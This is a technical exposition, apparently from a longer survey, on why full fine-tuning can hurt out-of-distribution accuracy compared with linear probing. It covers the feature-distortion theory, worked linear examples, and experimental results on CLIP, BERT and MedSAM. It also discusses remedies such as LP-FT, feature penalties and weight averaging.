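Theorem 3.5 compares linear probing with fine-tuning when the training data fill an m-dimensional subspace, with m between k and d − k. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's goes to zero, with probability approaching 1, no matter when fine-tuning stops. This happens because the square root of linear probing's error is at most proportional to ε, while fine-tuning's error stays above a positive constant.

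The theorem also requires the ideal features to be visible in the training data. If a feature is zero on every training input, a probe cannot learn its weight.

For Gaussian inputs, Kumar and colleagues prove that probing outperforms fine-tuning when the feature error ε is below a threshold. With the sizes above, 25,000 training examples and a 10% chance of failure, that threshold is about 0.00002 times an unspecified constant. On the same scale, two extractors with nothing in common are 1.41 apart, so this is an extremely strict requirement for a pretrained network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so probing may also outperform fine-tuning with much cruder features, though the proof doesn't guarantee this.

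On ID data, fine-tuning does better than linear probing, the reverse of their OOD ranking. Proposition 3.6 shows this for imperfect pretrained features, meaning that no head can reproduce the correct function from them. In this case, fine-tuning almost surely reaches zero ID error if it converges, while linear probing does not.

An example with three input coordinates shows how fine-tuning can do better than linear probing on the directions in the training data and worse on a direction outside it. Let the correct output be 4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃, and let the pretrained feature have weights (1, 2, 1), so that it overweights the second coordinate. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with target 4. No single head fits both examples with this feature, so linear probing gives the compromise v = 2.4, with outputs of 2.4 and 4.8. Fine-tuning also changes the first two feature weights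 and fits both examples exactly, with a final head of 1.92. On (0, 0, 1), the correct output is 4, but linear probing outputs 2.4 and fine-tuning outputs only 1.92.

### Where the premises give way

Whether this result bears on real networks depends on the premises, and each of them is open to challenge.

The proof's most obvious assumption is linearity. In a deep network, fine-tuning can change the features of an input orthogonal to all the training inputs, so the step the proof depends on is no longer exact. Kumar and colleagues suggest extending the proof through the neural tangent kernel, with the number of weights replacing the number of input coordinates, but they do not carry this out. Their slides for a talk on the paper list non-linear networks and classification among the open questions.

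The assumption of good features matters more. Suppose pretraining in the two-coordinate example instead produces b = (1, 2), which gives the second coordinate twice the weight it should have. Linear probing still ends at v = 4 and outputs 8 on (0, 1). Fine-tuning still ends at v ≈ 1.88, because b₂ plays no part in training, and outputs about 3.76. The correct value is 4, so fine-tuning is much more accurate here.

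Fine-tuning does better here by luck. Pretraining made b₂ about twice as large as it should be, fine-tuning left the head about half as large as it should be, and the two errors nearly cancel. With b = (1, 0.5), the errors compound instead, so fine-tuning outputs 0.94 and linear probing outputs 2. In this family of examples with positive b₂, probing does better when b₂ is below about 1.36, and fine-tuning does better above that.

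Such cancellation explains the minus sign before ε in Theorem 3.3. The guaranteed error falls as ε grows, although one would expect worse features to raise it. Kumar and colleagues think accidental cancellation is very unlikely and hope later work can make this precise. In one dimension it is not so rare, because any sufficiently large overestimate of b₂ produces it. But with many features and many untouched directions, the errors would have to match in all of them at once, which makes Kumar and colleagues' view plausible.

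The amount of distortion also depends on the scale of the features, which the theory fixes by requiring rows of length 1. If pretraining had produced b = (4, 4), the ideal head would be 1, and fine-tuning with the head starting at zero would end with an output of 3.89 on (0, 1), close to the correct value of 4. With b rescaled to length 1, the output is 1.37, even though both extractors carry the same information and give the same linear probe. The difference arises because larger features need only a small head to fit the data, and a small head produces only weak gradients for the extractor.

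If the new task has the same categories as the old one, training can start from the old head instead of a new one, and φ may then be small.

The limit on the number of data directions excludes datasets that span the whole input space. Adding (0, 1) with target 4 to the training set makes fine-tuning correct everywhere in the example. Kumar and colleagues note that with very few training examples, even test inputs from the same distribution have parts outside the span of the training data. In their slides, they therefore present few-shot learning and distribution shift as two causes of the same failure. Collecting more data from the same population fixes the problem in few-shot learning, but not necessarily under distribution shift.

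Finally, OOD inputs may lie in the span of the training inputs. In the three-coordinate example, the input (5, −3, 0) lies in this span, though it is far from both training inputs. Fine-tuning gives the correct output of 8, while linear probing gives −2.4. The argument for fine-tuning on ID data applies unchanged to such inputs.

### Starting from a probed head

If the misaligned head causes the distortion, aligning the head first should prevent it. This is the reasoning behind LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes all the weights. Practitioners had used this sequence before Kumar and colleagues gave it a theoretical motivation in terms of OOD error.

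In the two-coordinate example with b = (1, 1), the probe reaches v = 4. The training error is then zero, so every gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves both layers unchanged. Proposition 3.7 generalises this to show that, with perfect pretrained features and the same conditions on the angles, LP-FT has zero OOD error throughout fine-tuning, while fine-tuning from a random head always has positive OOD error.

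The proposition covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone already has zero OOD error and the second stage cannot reduce it further. Kumar and colleagues call it a first-cut result, and their slides describe the analysis of LP-FT as "very toy". For imperfect features, where the second stage would be useful, they prove no upper bound on LP-FT's OOD error. The conserved quantity is enough to show that fine-tuning from a bad head must go wrong somewhere, but not that fine-tuning from a good head works, and the path of the weights generally has no closed formula from which to work this out.

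LP-FT can do better or worse than plain fine-tuning, depending on the case. In the three-coordinate example, LP-FT starts at v = 2.4, ends at v ≈ 2.46, and fits both training inputs exactly. It outputs 2.46 on (0, 0, 1), which is slightly better than linear probing and clearly better than fine-tuning from zero. With b = (1, 2), however, the probe already fits the single training example at v = 4, so the fine-tuning stage changes nothing. LP-FT then makes the same mistake as the probe on (0, 1), outputting 8, while plain fine-tuning outputs 3.76.

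Another way to make most of the fitting happen in the head is to give it a larger learning rate. If the extractor's learning rate is a hundredth of the head's, the conserved quantity in the first example becomes v² − 100b₁², and fine-tuning from zero ends with an output of 3.75 on (0, 1).

Another approach is to penalise the extractor's distance from its pretrained weights. In the first example, this would eventually bring the network to v = 4 and b = (1, 1), the only point where both the error and the penalty are zero. The penalty may work less well in larger networks. Kumar and colleagues point out that regularisation can create bad local minima in two-layer linear networks. They suspect that a random head pushes the weights into a different part of the loss landscape early on, and that the penalty does not bring them back.

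### Keeping the old head, and adding depth

Linear networks can be analysed without the third premise, a new head. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) studies a network that has learned one linear function perfectly and then continues training, head included, on another. The weights of the old (source) function are θ_S, and those of the new (target) function are θ_T.

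With a single layer, fine-tuning leaves the component of the weights outside the training span at its θ_S value, so the error on new inputs comes entirely from the part of θ_T − θ_S outside that span. The distance between the two functions therefore does not reliably predict how well fine-tuning will work. In simulations with 1,000 input coordinates, 50 directions had five times the variance of the rest. When the two functions differed only in those 50 directions, the test error fell to zero well before the number of examples reached 1,000. An equally large difference in the lower-variance directions was much harder to remove.

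Depth changes the untouched part. Suppose the network has L layers and its weights were balanced before pretraining, which near-zero initial weights roughly achieve. Shachaf and colleagues prove that fine-tuning to zero training error gives

final weights = (‖final weights‖ / ‖θ_S‖)^((L−1)/L) × (θ_S outside the span) + (θ_T inside the span).

Only the first layer receives the input directly, so only its response to the untouched directions stays fixed. The later layers can still rescale the first layer's output. If fine-tuning has to enlarge the outputs, part of that enlargement also affects the untouched directions.

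For θ_S = (1, 1), θ_T = (4, 4) and the single training input (1, 0), the output on (0, 1) depends on depth as follows:

| Number of layers | Output on (0, 1), correct value 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 3.18 |
| no limit | 4.00 |

When the source and target functions point in the same direction and differ only in scale, the error vanishes in the limit of infinite depth, even with one training example. If they point in different directions, the later layers enlarge the wrong function along with the right one.

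Their final result for linear networks directly counters the case for probing. After balanced pretraining on one source function, a network with its first layer frozen can output only multiples of that function, however much data from the new task it trains on. In their experiments with two-layer networks and small initial weights, the frozen network did poorly, and fine-tuning needed less data than training from scratch.

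The two theories are compatible because they assume different pretraining. Kumar and colleagues assume k features that together contain what the new task needs. Shachaf and colleagues derive the features from pretraining on a single function, which leaves the first layer with only one useful direction. Freezing that layer preserves a representation too poor for the new task. Shachaf and colleagues suggest larger initial weights or several source tasks as possible remedies.

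### How pretraining makes features good or bad

The quality of the pretrained features is therefore the central issue, and later theorists have tried to derive it instead of assuming it. *Features are fate* (2024) studies deep linear networks under gradient flow and identifies when transfer beats training on the target task alone. In its analysis, the features learned in pretraining are the main predictor of success.

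*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) makes such a comparison for very wide linear networks. The researchers pretrain on a source function, then freeze the features and train only the head. They call this fine-tuning, but it corresponds to linear probing here. The inputs are random and vary equally in all directions, and the target task has fewer examples than input coordinates, so ordinary test inputs have parts outside the span of the training inputs.

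In their units, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. If ν is the number of target examples per input coordinate, a linear model without pretraining has a loss of 1 − ν. With unlimited source data, pretraining strengthens the features along the source function by an amount χ, and the loss becomes

(1 − ν) × [1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)],

where α is the cosine of the angle between the source and target functions. For ν = 0.5 and χ = 4, the loss is 0.06 when the functions coincide, 0.39 when α is 0.5 and 0.5 when they are unrelated. Pretraining on unlimited data never hurts in this model, because it amplifies one direction without deleting the others.

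When source data is limited, the features also amplify a direction that reflects chance patterns in the source sample. Lauditi and colleagues show that this can make the pretrained features worse than having none, particularly when there is plenty of target data to learn from directly.

Pretraining can also make features too specialised to the source task. In the limit of very strong feature learning, all features collapse onto one direction. With ample source data, the loss is 1 − α², however many target examples there are. For α = 0.5 this is 0.75, while a model without pretraining reaches a loss of 0.5 with half as many target examples as coordinates. Freezing the extractor would prevent distortion of these features, but they would be too specialised to be worth preserving.

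The relative size of the weights in different layers also matters, as the example with b = (4, 4) suggested. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights, and finds four regimes of fine-tuning that depend on the initial weights. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which improves generalisation on new tasks that need only some of those features. An extractor that changes easily causes the damage in Kumar and colleagues' example, but it helps when the new task doesn't need all the pretrained features.

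## Whether deep networks show the predicted distortion

The distortion theorem applies to two-layer linear networks. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested its predictions on deep image classifiers by comparing fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT on ten distribution shifts. Most of their networks were ResNet-50s, pretrained either on unlabelled images with MoCo or on captioned images with CLIP. For ImageNet, they used a CLIP vision transformer.

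The six training sets ranged from about 20,000 to over a million images. For each one, the researchers tried several learning rates, chose the best rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out ID images, and averaged three runs, except on ImageNet, where they ran each setting once. They used OOD images only for evaluation.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
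| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on five of the six in-distribution test sets but less accurate on eight of the ten out-of-distribution test sets, as the theory predicts. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) had the highest average accuracy on both kinds of test set.

The size of the effect varies widely between datasets. The next table gives fine-tuning's accuracy minus linear probing's, in percentage points. For the last column, Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the OOD data itself to choose both methods' settings and when to stop fine-tuning.

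| Training set | OOD test | ID gap | OOD gap | OOD gap, settings chosen on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | +5.5 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | +5.5 | +9.6 | +9.6 |
| Entity-30 (e.g. fruit, insects) | new subtypes | +3.0 | −2.5 | −5.1 |
| Living-17 (animals) | new subtypes | +0.6 | −4.4 | −3.8 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art, paintings | −4.9 | −24.2 | −20.5 |
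| FMoW (satellite images), North America | Africa and Europe | +7.4 | −4.6 | +3.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | +2.0 | −18.2 | −18.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | +2.0 | −5.9 | −5.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | +2.0 | −17.9 | −18.3 |

Most of the average OOD gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven tests, fine-tuning trails by only 1.2 points on average.

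DomainNet is mixed evidence, because fine-tuning also did worse than the probe on new sketches from the training distribution. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small. But fine-tuning's deficit was still five times as large outside the training distribution as within it. On photographs, the fine-tuned network reached 55% and the probe 87%. CLIP's pretraining included photographs, so fine-tuning on sketches either damaged features that already worked for photographs or produced a head that no longer suited them.

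The three largest gaps all come from CLIP networks. Kumar and colleagues expect the gap to grow as pretrained features improve, but their results on Living-17 don't consistently follow that pattern. The OOD gap was 11.3 points with a CLIP ResNet-50 and 4.4 with MoCo, even though a linear probe was less accurate OOD on the CLIP features (78.6%) than on the MoCo features (82.2%). With the CLIP vision transformer, the probe reached 87.6% and the gap was 6.1 points. The gap therefore also depends on something about the pretraining other than probe accuracy.

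### Other explanations for the accuracy gap

Early stopping recovered only part of the OOD accuracy lost in fine-tuning, which suggests that overfitting the ID data does not fully explain the loss. With the stopping point chosen on OOD data, fine-tuning's average rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%. This fits the theorem, which bounds the error at every moment of training. However, fine-tuning nearly caught up with linear probing on STL and overtook it on the satellite images, though the margin of error there was as large as the lead.

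A difference in ID accuracy can't explain LP-FT's advantage over fine-tuning. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 checkpoints at which both methods had an ID accuracy of 97.2%, the LP-FT network reached 90.2% on STL and the fine-tuned one 81.8%. The methods also differed on ImageNet, where only fine-tuning trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. Removing the cropping and flipping made fine-tuning worse on both ID and OOD data, so they did not cause its deficit.

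The theory also predicts that fine-tuning should do better than probing when the pretrained features are poor, because preserving them then has less value. Kumar and colleagues tested this by repeating the Living-17 experiment using a network pretrained with MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the method, whose accuracy on ImageNet was 10% lower. Fine-tuning did better on both ID data (96% against 92%) and OOD data (71% against 66%). It should also do better when the OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and it did on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

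A simpler account also predicts these two reversals: fine-tuning improves the features for the new task, but the improvement carries over less to more distant inputs. Fine-tuning would then have its largest advantage when the original features are poor or the test data are close to the training data. This explains why fine-tuning's advantage shrinks as the shift grows, but not why it becomes an 18-point deficit. Fine-tuning must also do some kind of harm, though accuracy alone does not show that uneven feature change causes it.

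### How far the features moved

Kumar and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by measuring how far training moved each image's features. The table gives the average Euclidean distances, multiplied by 100, for the four datasets that can be compared in detail:

| Dataset | Fine-tuning, ID | Fine-tuning, OOD | OOD as share of ID | LP-FT, ID | LP-FT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 85% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
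| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 77% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 115% | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, ID features moved 2.23 under fine-tuning and 0.07 under LP-FT, and OOD features moved less under both. ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is fine-tuning on the satellite images, where linear probing still had higher OOD accuracy than fine-tuning under the standard protocol. The distances are not comparable between rows because the networks differ, and their feature vectors may differ in length.

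OOD features moved less than ID features, which supports the theory, but in Living-17 they still moved 89% as far. The linear model predicts no movement for inputs wholly outside the training span, but it could produce this ratio if OOD inputs lay partly inside the span. If training changed all directions in the span by the same amount, an OOD input as long as an ID input would need a component inside the span with 89% of its length and a component outside with 46%. The ratio is therefore equally compatible with training leaving a sizeable part of the OOD input untouched and with a deep network in which no direction stays untouched.

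Distances also omit the direction of movement, which determines whether one head can still work for both ID and OOD inputs. If every feature vector moved by the same amount in the same direction, the ratio would be 100% and a change in the head's bias could compensate exactly. The ratio would also be 100% if ID and OOD features moved equally far in opposite directions, but the mismatch could then be severe. So an 11% difference in distance is weak evidence that distortion caused the 4.4-point loss on Living-17.

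On Entity-30, LP-FT moved ID features about a hundredth as far as fine-tuning did, yet both reached nearly the same ID accuracy (93.7% and 93.6%). Most of the movement in ordinary fine-tuning was therefore unnecessary for the new task. But on the satellite images, LP-FT reached only 51.8% ID accuracy, compared with 56.5% for fine-tuning, possibly because the pretrained features there needed more improvement.

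According to the theory, features move little under LP-FT because the head is well aligned. But the distances alone are not enough to distinguish this cause from two others. A head with large weights can turn a small change in features into a large change in output, and a low learning rate reduces movement whatever the head. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT tended to do best with smaller learning rates, so on ImageNet they searched a range ten times lower for LP-FT than for fine-tuning.

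### Text models and the depth of the change

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, used a measure that, unlike Euclidean distance, ignores rotations. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 words or word pieces in context, once with the original BERT and once with the fine-tuned version. The measure is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, which is 1 if the pattern has not changed.

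Fine-tuning BERT changed its upper-layer representations much more on new examples of the training task than on random sentences from Wikipedia. This held for both MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The image experiments showed the same ordering.

Wikipedia was part of BERT's pretraining data, however, so it is not entirely unfamiliar text. SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so its task examples differ from the control sentences mainly in their form, a question followed by a passage. Merchant and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with single sentences, using only the first MNLI sentence or only the SQuAD question, and found similar trends. They did not measure accuracy on unfamiliar text, so their experiment does not show whether the uneven change did any harm.

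The changes were also concentrated in certain layers. On Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI model's second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 of 12, while a third model, trained to parse grammar, began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. Freezing the lower layers barely affected MNLI accuracy until the freeze reached the last two layers. Accuracy was measured on the fine-tuning tasks, so these results show which layers a task needs to change but not how freezing affects performance on unfamiliar inputs.

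Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, found the same concentration in 15 language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, including two kinds that are not transformers. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, representations changed more in layers closer to the output. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2. Billa used either the pretrained head or no head, so features can change without a new, randomly initialised head.

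Later layers might change more simply because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. The change still grew towards the output in 10 of 12 runs on models of up to 350 million weights whose layers run their two main components in sequence. It did so in only 2 of 8 runs on models that run the components in parallel. The difference between the two designs was smaller in models with about 1.3 billion weights. Update size therefore explains much of the pattern in some small models but not in others.

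The depth pattern matters for the linear theory because the relevant span for a late layer is the span of the activations it receives, not of the raw pixels or words. A sketch and a photograph of a dog share little at the pixel level but may produce similar activations several layers up. An update to a late layer would then move the features of both, which may be one reason OOD features move nearly as far as ID features.

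### A medical network on unfamiliar scans

In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) measured both feature change and performance on inputs much less like the fine-tuning data. They studied MedSAM, which outlines a structure in a medical image after a user draws a box around it. An encoder turns the image into features, and a small decoder turns the features and the box into an outline. They used six methods to adapt the network to photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on other skin photographs, breast ultrasound images and mammograms. They measured the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1.

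On ultrasound images and mammograms, all six adapted networks did worse on average than the original. Performance dropped more when the decoder's activations had changed more. Across the decoder layers, the correlation between CKA similarity to the original network and the change in Dice score ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. For the encoder layers, it was below 0.1. On images similar to the training data, neither the encoder nor the decoder showed a strong relationship. Haralovic and colleagues treat the significance tests as descriptive only, because many of the observations share images and networks.

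If the decoder is treated as a rough counterpart of the head, the result agrees with Kumar and colleagues' view that feature movement is not harmful by itself. But a more mundane explanation is that the correlation only reflects the damage to the outline and doesn't explain it. The decoder's last activations nearly determine the outline, so when they change a lot, the outline changes too, and most changes make it worse if the original network handled the unfamiliar scan well.

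Comparing the methods comes closer to a causal test. Several of the methods use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose output is added to that of the frozen weights.

| What the researchers trained | Learning rate | Change in Dice on ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 0.0001 | −0.052 |
| Encoder only, with LoRA | 0.0001 | −0.043 |
| Encoder and decoder, with LoRA | 0.0001 | −0.176 |
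| Encoder and decoder, all weights | 0.00001 | −0.018 |

The two LoRA versions used the same learning rate and rank, and differed only in whether the decoder could adapt. Adapting both parts caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from adapting each part alone. This would be expected if the encoder and decoder adjust to each other on skin photographs and no longer work well together on other images. However, the run in the last row also trained both parts and lost the least. It used a tenth of the learning rate and smaller batches, so the size of the updates may matter more than which parts receive them.

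### Changing how the head learns

If a misaligned head causes the damage, changing only the head's starting point or speed should reduce it. Kumar and colleagues tried several such changes on Living-17, along with two ways of holding the extractor in place:

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a tenfold learning rate for the head | 97.2% | 80.4% |
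| Fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Frozen extractor plus a trainable side network | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Linear probing | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| LP-FT | 97.8% | 82.6% |

The faster head closed 60% of the OOD gap between fine-tuning and linear probing, and the weight penalty closed about half. Neither changed ID accuracy noticeably, so the OOD gains did not come from learning the task better. The side network, which starts from random weights and adds its output to the frozen features, did better OOD but worse ID.

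Results from different laboratories give an idea of how much the starting head matters on ImageNet. CLIP's text encoder can turn a class name into a list of weights for that class. The resulting head works without any training, and the extractor and head together are called the zero-shot model. Kumar and colleagues instead fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer starting from a random head. It reached 81.7% on ImageNet and averaged 48.1% on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists results from earlier work that fine-tuned the same pretrained network, apparently with a head made from class names. That model reached 81.3% on ImageNet and averaged 59.1% on the same four tests.

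ID accuracy is nearly equal in the two cases, but OOD accuracy differs by 11 points, in the direction the theory predicts. Kumar and colleagues' averages imply about 60.6% for LP-FT on these tests, so a head trained by linear probing and a head made from class names seem to help by similar amounts. The laboratories did not coordinate their learning rates or other settings, so some of the 11 points may be due to differences in those settings rather than to the head.

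A good starting head does not prevent all damage. The fine-tuned network in Morelli and colleagues' list scored 71.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 77.7% for the zero-shot model. In Kumar and colleagues' Living-17 experiments, LP-FT had the highest ID accuracy with both CLIP networks, but its OOD accuracy was lower than linear probing's, by 1.6 points with the ResNet-50 and 1.5 points with the vision transformer.

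On more distant tasks, LP-FT can lose information that the original network had. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CLIP network on one dataset, then trained new linear probes on its features for other datasets. They compared six methods, including LP-FT and fine-tuning from a head made from class names. After fine-tuning on satellite images, probe accuracy fell on every other dataset under every method, including on cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, except on a texture dataset under a method that combined a probed head with a penalty on weight change.

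This loss differs from the one in Kumar and colleagues' theorem. In the linear model, a new probe trained on features outside the training span would lose no accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a new probe for every dataset, and accuracy still fell. The updates from satellite images must therefore have changed the features of cars and traffic signs in ways that no new linear head could fully correct.

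### Penalising changes in the features

A more direct intervention adds a penalty to the training loss for changing the features. For each training image, the penalty is a constant times the squared distance between the features from the network being trained and those from a frozen copy of the original. The head can still change freely, and the features can change where the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

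Morelli and colleagues applied this penalty to the last layer of a CLIP vision transformer during fine-tuning on ImageNet. They used CKA and a sparse autoencoder to measure how similar the features were to those of the original network. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable visual concepts. Another method, SAE-FT, penalises a change in features if it activates dictionary entries that were inactive in the original network.

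| Network | CKA with original | Dictionary entries preserved | ImageNet accuracy | Average on the four OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 1.00 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.40 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on feature distance | 1.00 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Fine-tuned with SAE-FT | 0.99 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

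The penalty raised OOD accuracy by 5.4 points over plain fine-tuning, although it was computed only on ImageNet images. This result fits the distortion theory well. If training changes ID features more than OOD features, holding the ID features in place keeps the two consistent without any OOD examples. The result also fits the broader idea that any restraint on a large network helps it generalise, which would explain why ID accuracy also rose. Morelli and colleagues took the accuracy figures for plain fine-tuning and weight averaging from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

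The results suggest that small changes in features can give better OOD accuracy than freezing the features completely. Kumar and colleagues' linear probe on the same CLIP network, which kept the features frozen, averaged 58.1% on the four tests, 6.4 points below the network with the feature penalty. The two started from different heads, so the comparison is not exact.

The penalty should help less when the original features do not suit the task. iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from camera traps, is a test of this because the zero-shot model scores only 11.0 out of 100 on its OOD data. Plain fine-tuning scored 35.6 there and the feature penalty 34.7. On the satellite images, where the zero-shot model did somewhat better, the penalty scored higher than plain fine-tuning (42.8% against 40.2% in the worst-performing group of test images). The difference on iWildCam is in the expected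 direction but too small to establish much, since SAE-FT's score on the same data had a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs.

It is less clear which layers need protection. Mukhoti and colleagues report that a penalty on the last layer alone did not effectively reduce the loss of information about other datasets. Their method, LDIFS, therefore penalises changes at several layers, and in their experiments on ten tasks it reduced this loss without lowering accuracy on the new task. Morelli and colleagues penalised only the last layer and recovered most of the OOD accuracy on ImageNet. However, the ImageNet tests contain the same categories as the training data, often in a different style, while Mukhoti and colleagues tested different tasks. A last-layer penalty on ImageNet images may protect the features of ImageNet categories in other styles without protecting those of traffic signs.

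### Averaging the old and new weights

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduces another intervention, WiSE-FT, which is applied after training. It takes a weighted average of each weight in the zero-shot model and the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned model, multiplying the first by 1 − α and the second by α, where α is between 0 and 1.

The two-coordinate example from the theory shows why this could reduce distortion. Linear probing ended with a head of 4 and features (1, 1), and fine-tuning ended with a head of 1.88 and features (2.13, 1). Averaging the two with α = 0.5 gives a head of 2.94 and features (1.56, 1). The output on the unfamiliar input (0, 1) rises from 1.88 after fine-tuning to 2.94, halving its distance from the correct value of 4. However, the averaged network outputs 4.60 on the training input, which both original networks fit exactly.

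There is no general reason for averaging weights to work in a deep network. Averaging two networks that were trained separately usually produces a network that performs no better than one with random weights. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* reports that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, presumably because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights. In Morelli and colleagues' table, the averaged network scores 5.3 points higher than the fine-tuned network on the out-of-distribution tests and slightly higher on ImageNet, whereas in the linear example a gain on one kind of test came with a loss on the other.

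Averaging the weights of the two networks also makes the features more like the original ones, raising CKA with the original from 0.40 to 0.83. Averaging the two networks' feature vectors instead gives only 0.67, so weight averaging does more than blend the two sets of features. The gain in accuracy may come from the restored features, or from combining two classifiers with different errors, which often improves accuracy regardless of changes in their internal features.

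Weight averaging depends on a good original model and on fine-tuned weights that have not moved too far from the original. On iWildCam, averaging scored 30.8 OOD with α = 0.5 and 33.1 with the best α, while plain fine-tuning scored 35.6. The best average was also worse on ID data. The comparison must therefore involve different training runs, because setting α = 1 in the same runs would have matched plain fine-tuning. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) also reports that averaging at the usual midpoint did not bring the usual improvement after fine-tuning on partly masked images. The paper suggests that the new weights may have left the low-loss region that the original and most ordinary fine-tuned weights share.

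### Similar geometry with different function

Preserving more of the original features does not steadily increase OOD accuracy. In Morelli and colleagues' table, the last three networks preserve 43%, 67% and 78% of the dictionary entries, but their OOD accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points. The network with the penalty on feature distance has a CKA of 1.00 with the original even though a third of the active dictionary entries changed. This is possible because directions with little variance have little effect on CKA.

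These similarity measurements also appear to come from ImageNet test images, which are in-distribution for the fine-tuning run, so they do not show how the features of unfamiliar images changed. They show that plain fine-tuning substantially reorganises the features of familiar images, and that methods which limit this reorganisation do better on unfamiliar ones.

A network can also stop using information it still has. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight grammatical and semantic properties on BERT before and after fine-tuning, and most scores fell by less than two points, even though the upper layers had changed considerably. Ruscio and colleagues found a clearer gap between retention and use at the output of language models that had learned to classify sentiment and then news topics. They divided the loss on the old task into two parts, one from confusing the old answers with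 each other and one from assigning probability to other words. The loss from other words increased in all 18 runs, while the loss from confusing the old answers decreased in 16.

In three runs of Pythia-410M, a small language model, accuracy on sentiment fell to zero because the model always gave some other word a higher probability than the correct answer. Of the two old answers, the model still ranked the correct one higher in 63%, 78% and 81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

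## How an update spreads between inputs in a non-linear network

In a linear extractor, a gradient step on one input does not change the features of an orthogonal one. Updates to deep networks seem less selective. In several of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images nearly as far as those of familiar ones. The linear rule still holds inside each layer, but it depends on the inner product of the activations entering that layer rather than of the raw inputs.

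### The linear rule in each layer

Suppose a layer receives activations h for the training input x and h′ for another input x′, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on x, before any non-linearity. A step with learning rate η then changes that layer's output on x′ by

−η (h·h′) δ.

If earlier layers train too, h′ itself also changes, which adds a second effect.

The linear invariance remains exact if the extractor is a single layer of weights followed by a non-linearity, because the first layer still receives the raw inputs. The invariance fails from the second layer on, because a non-linearity can make orthogonal inputs overlap.

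The most common non-linearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In a very wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases, two orthogonal inputs of equal length produce outputs that are independent normal variables before the ReLU. Their positive and negative products cancel, so the cosine between the two output vectors is 0. After the ReLU, no entry is negative, so the products no longer cancel. In units of the standard deviation before the ReLU, the average entry is now 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the average squared entry is 1/2. Because the two outputs are independent, their average product is the square of the average entry, or about 0.16. Dividing by 1/2 gives a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32.

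For inputs with any cosine ρ, the arc-cosine formula gives the cosine after the ReLU:

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π.

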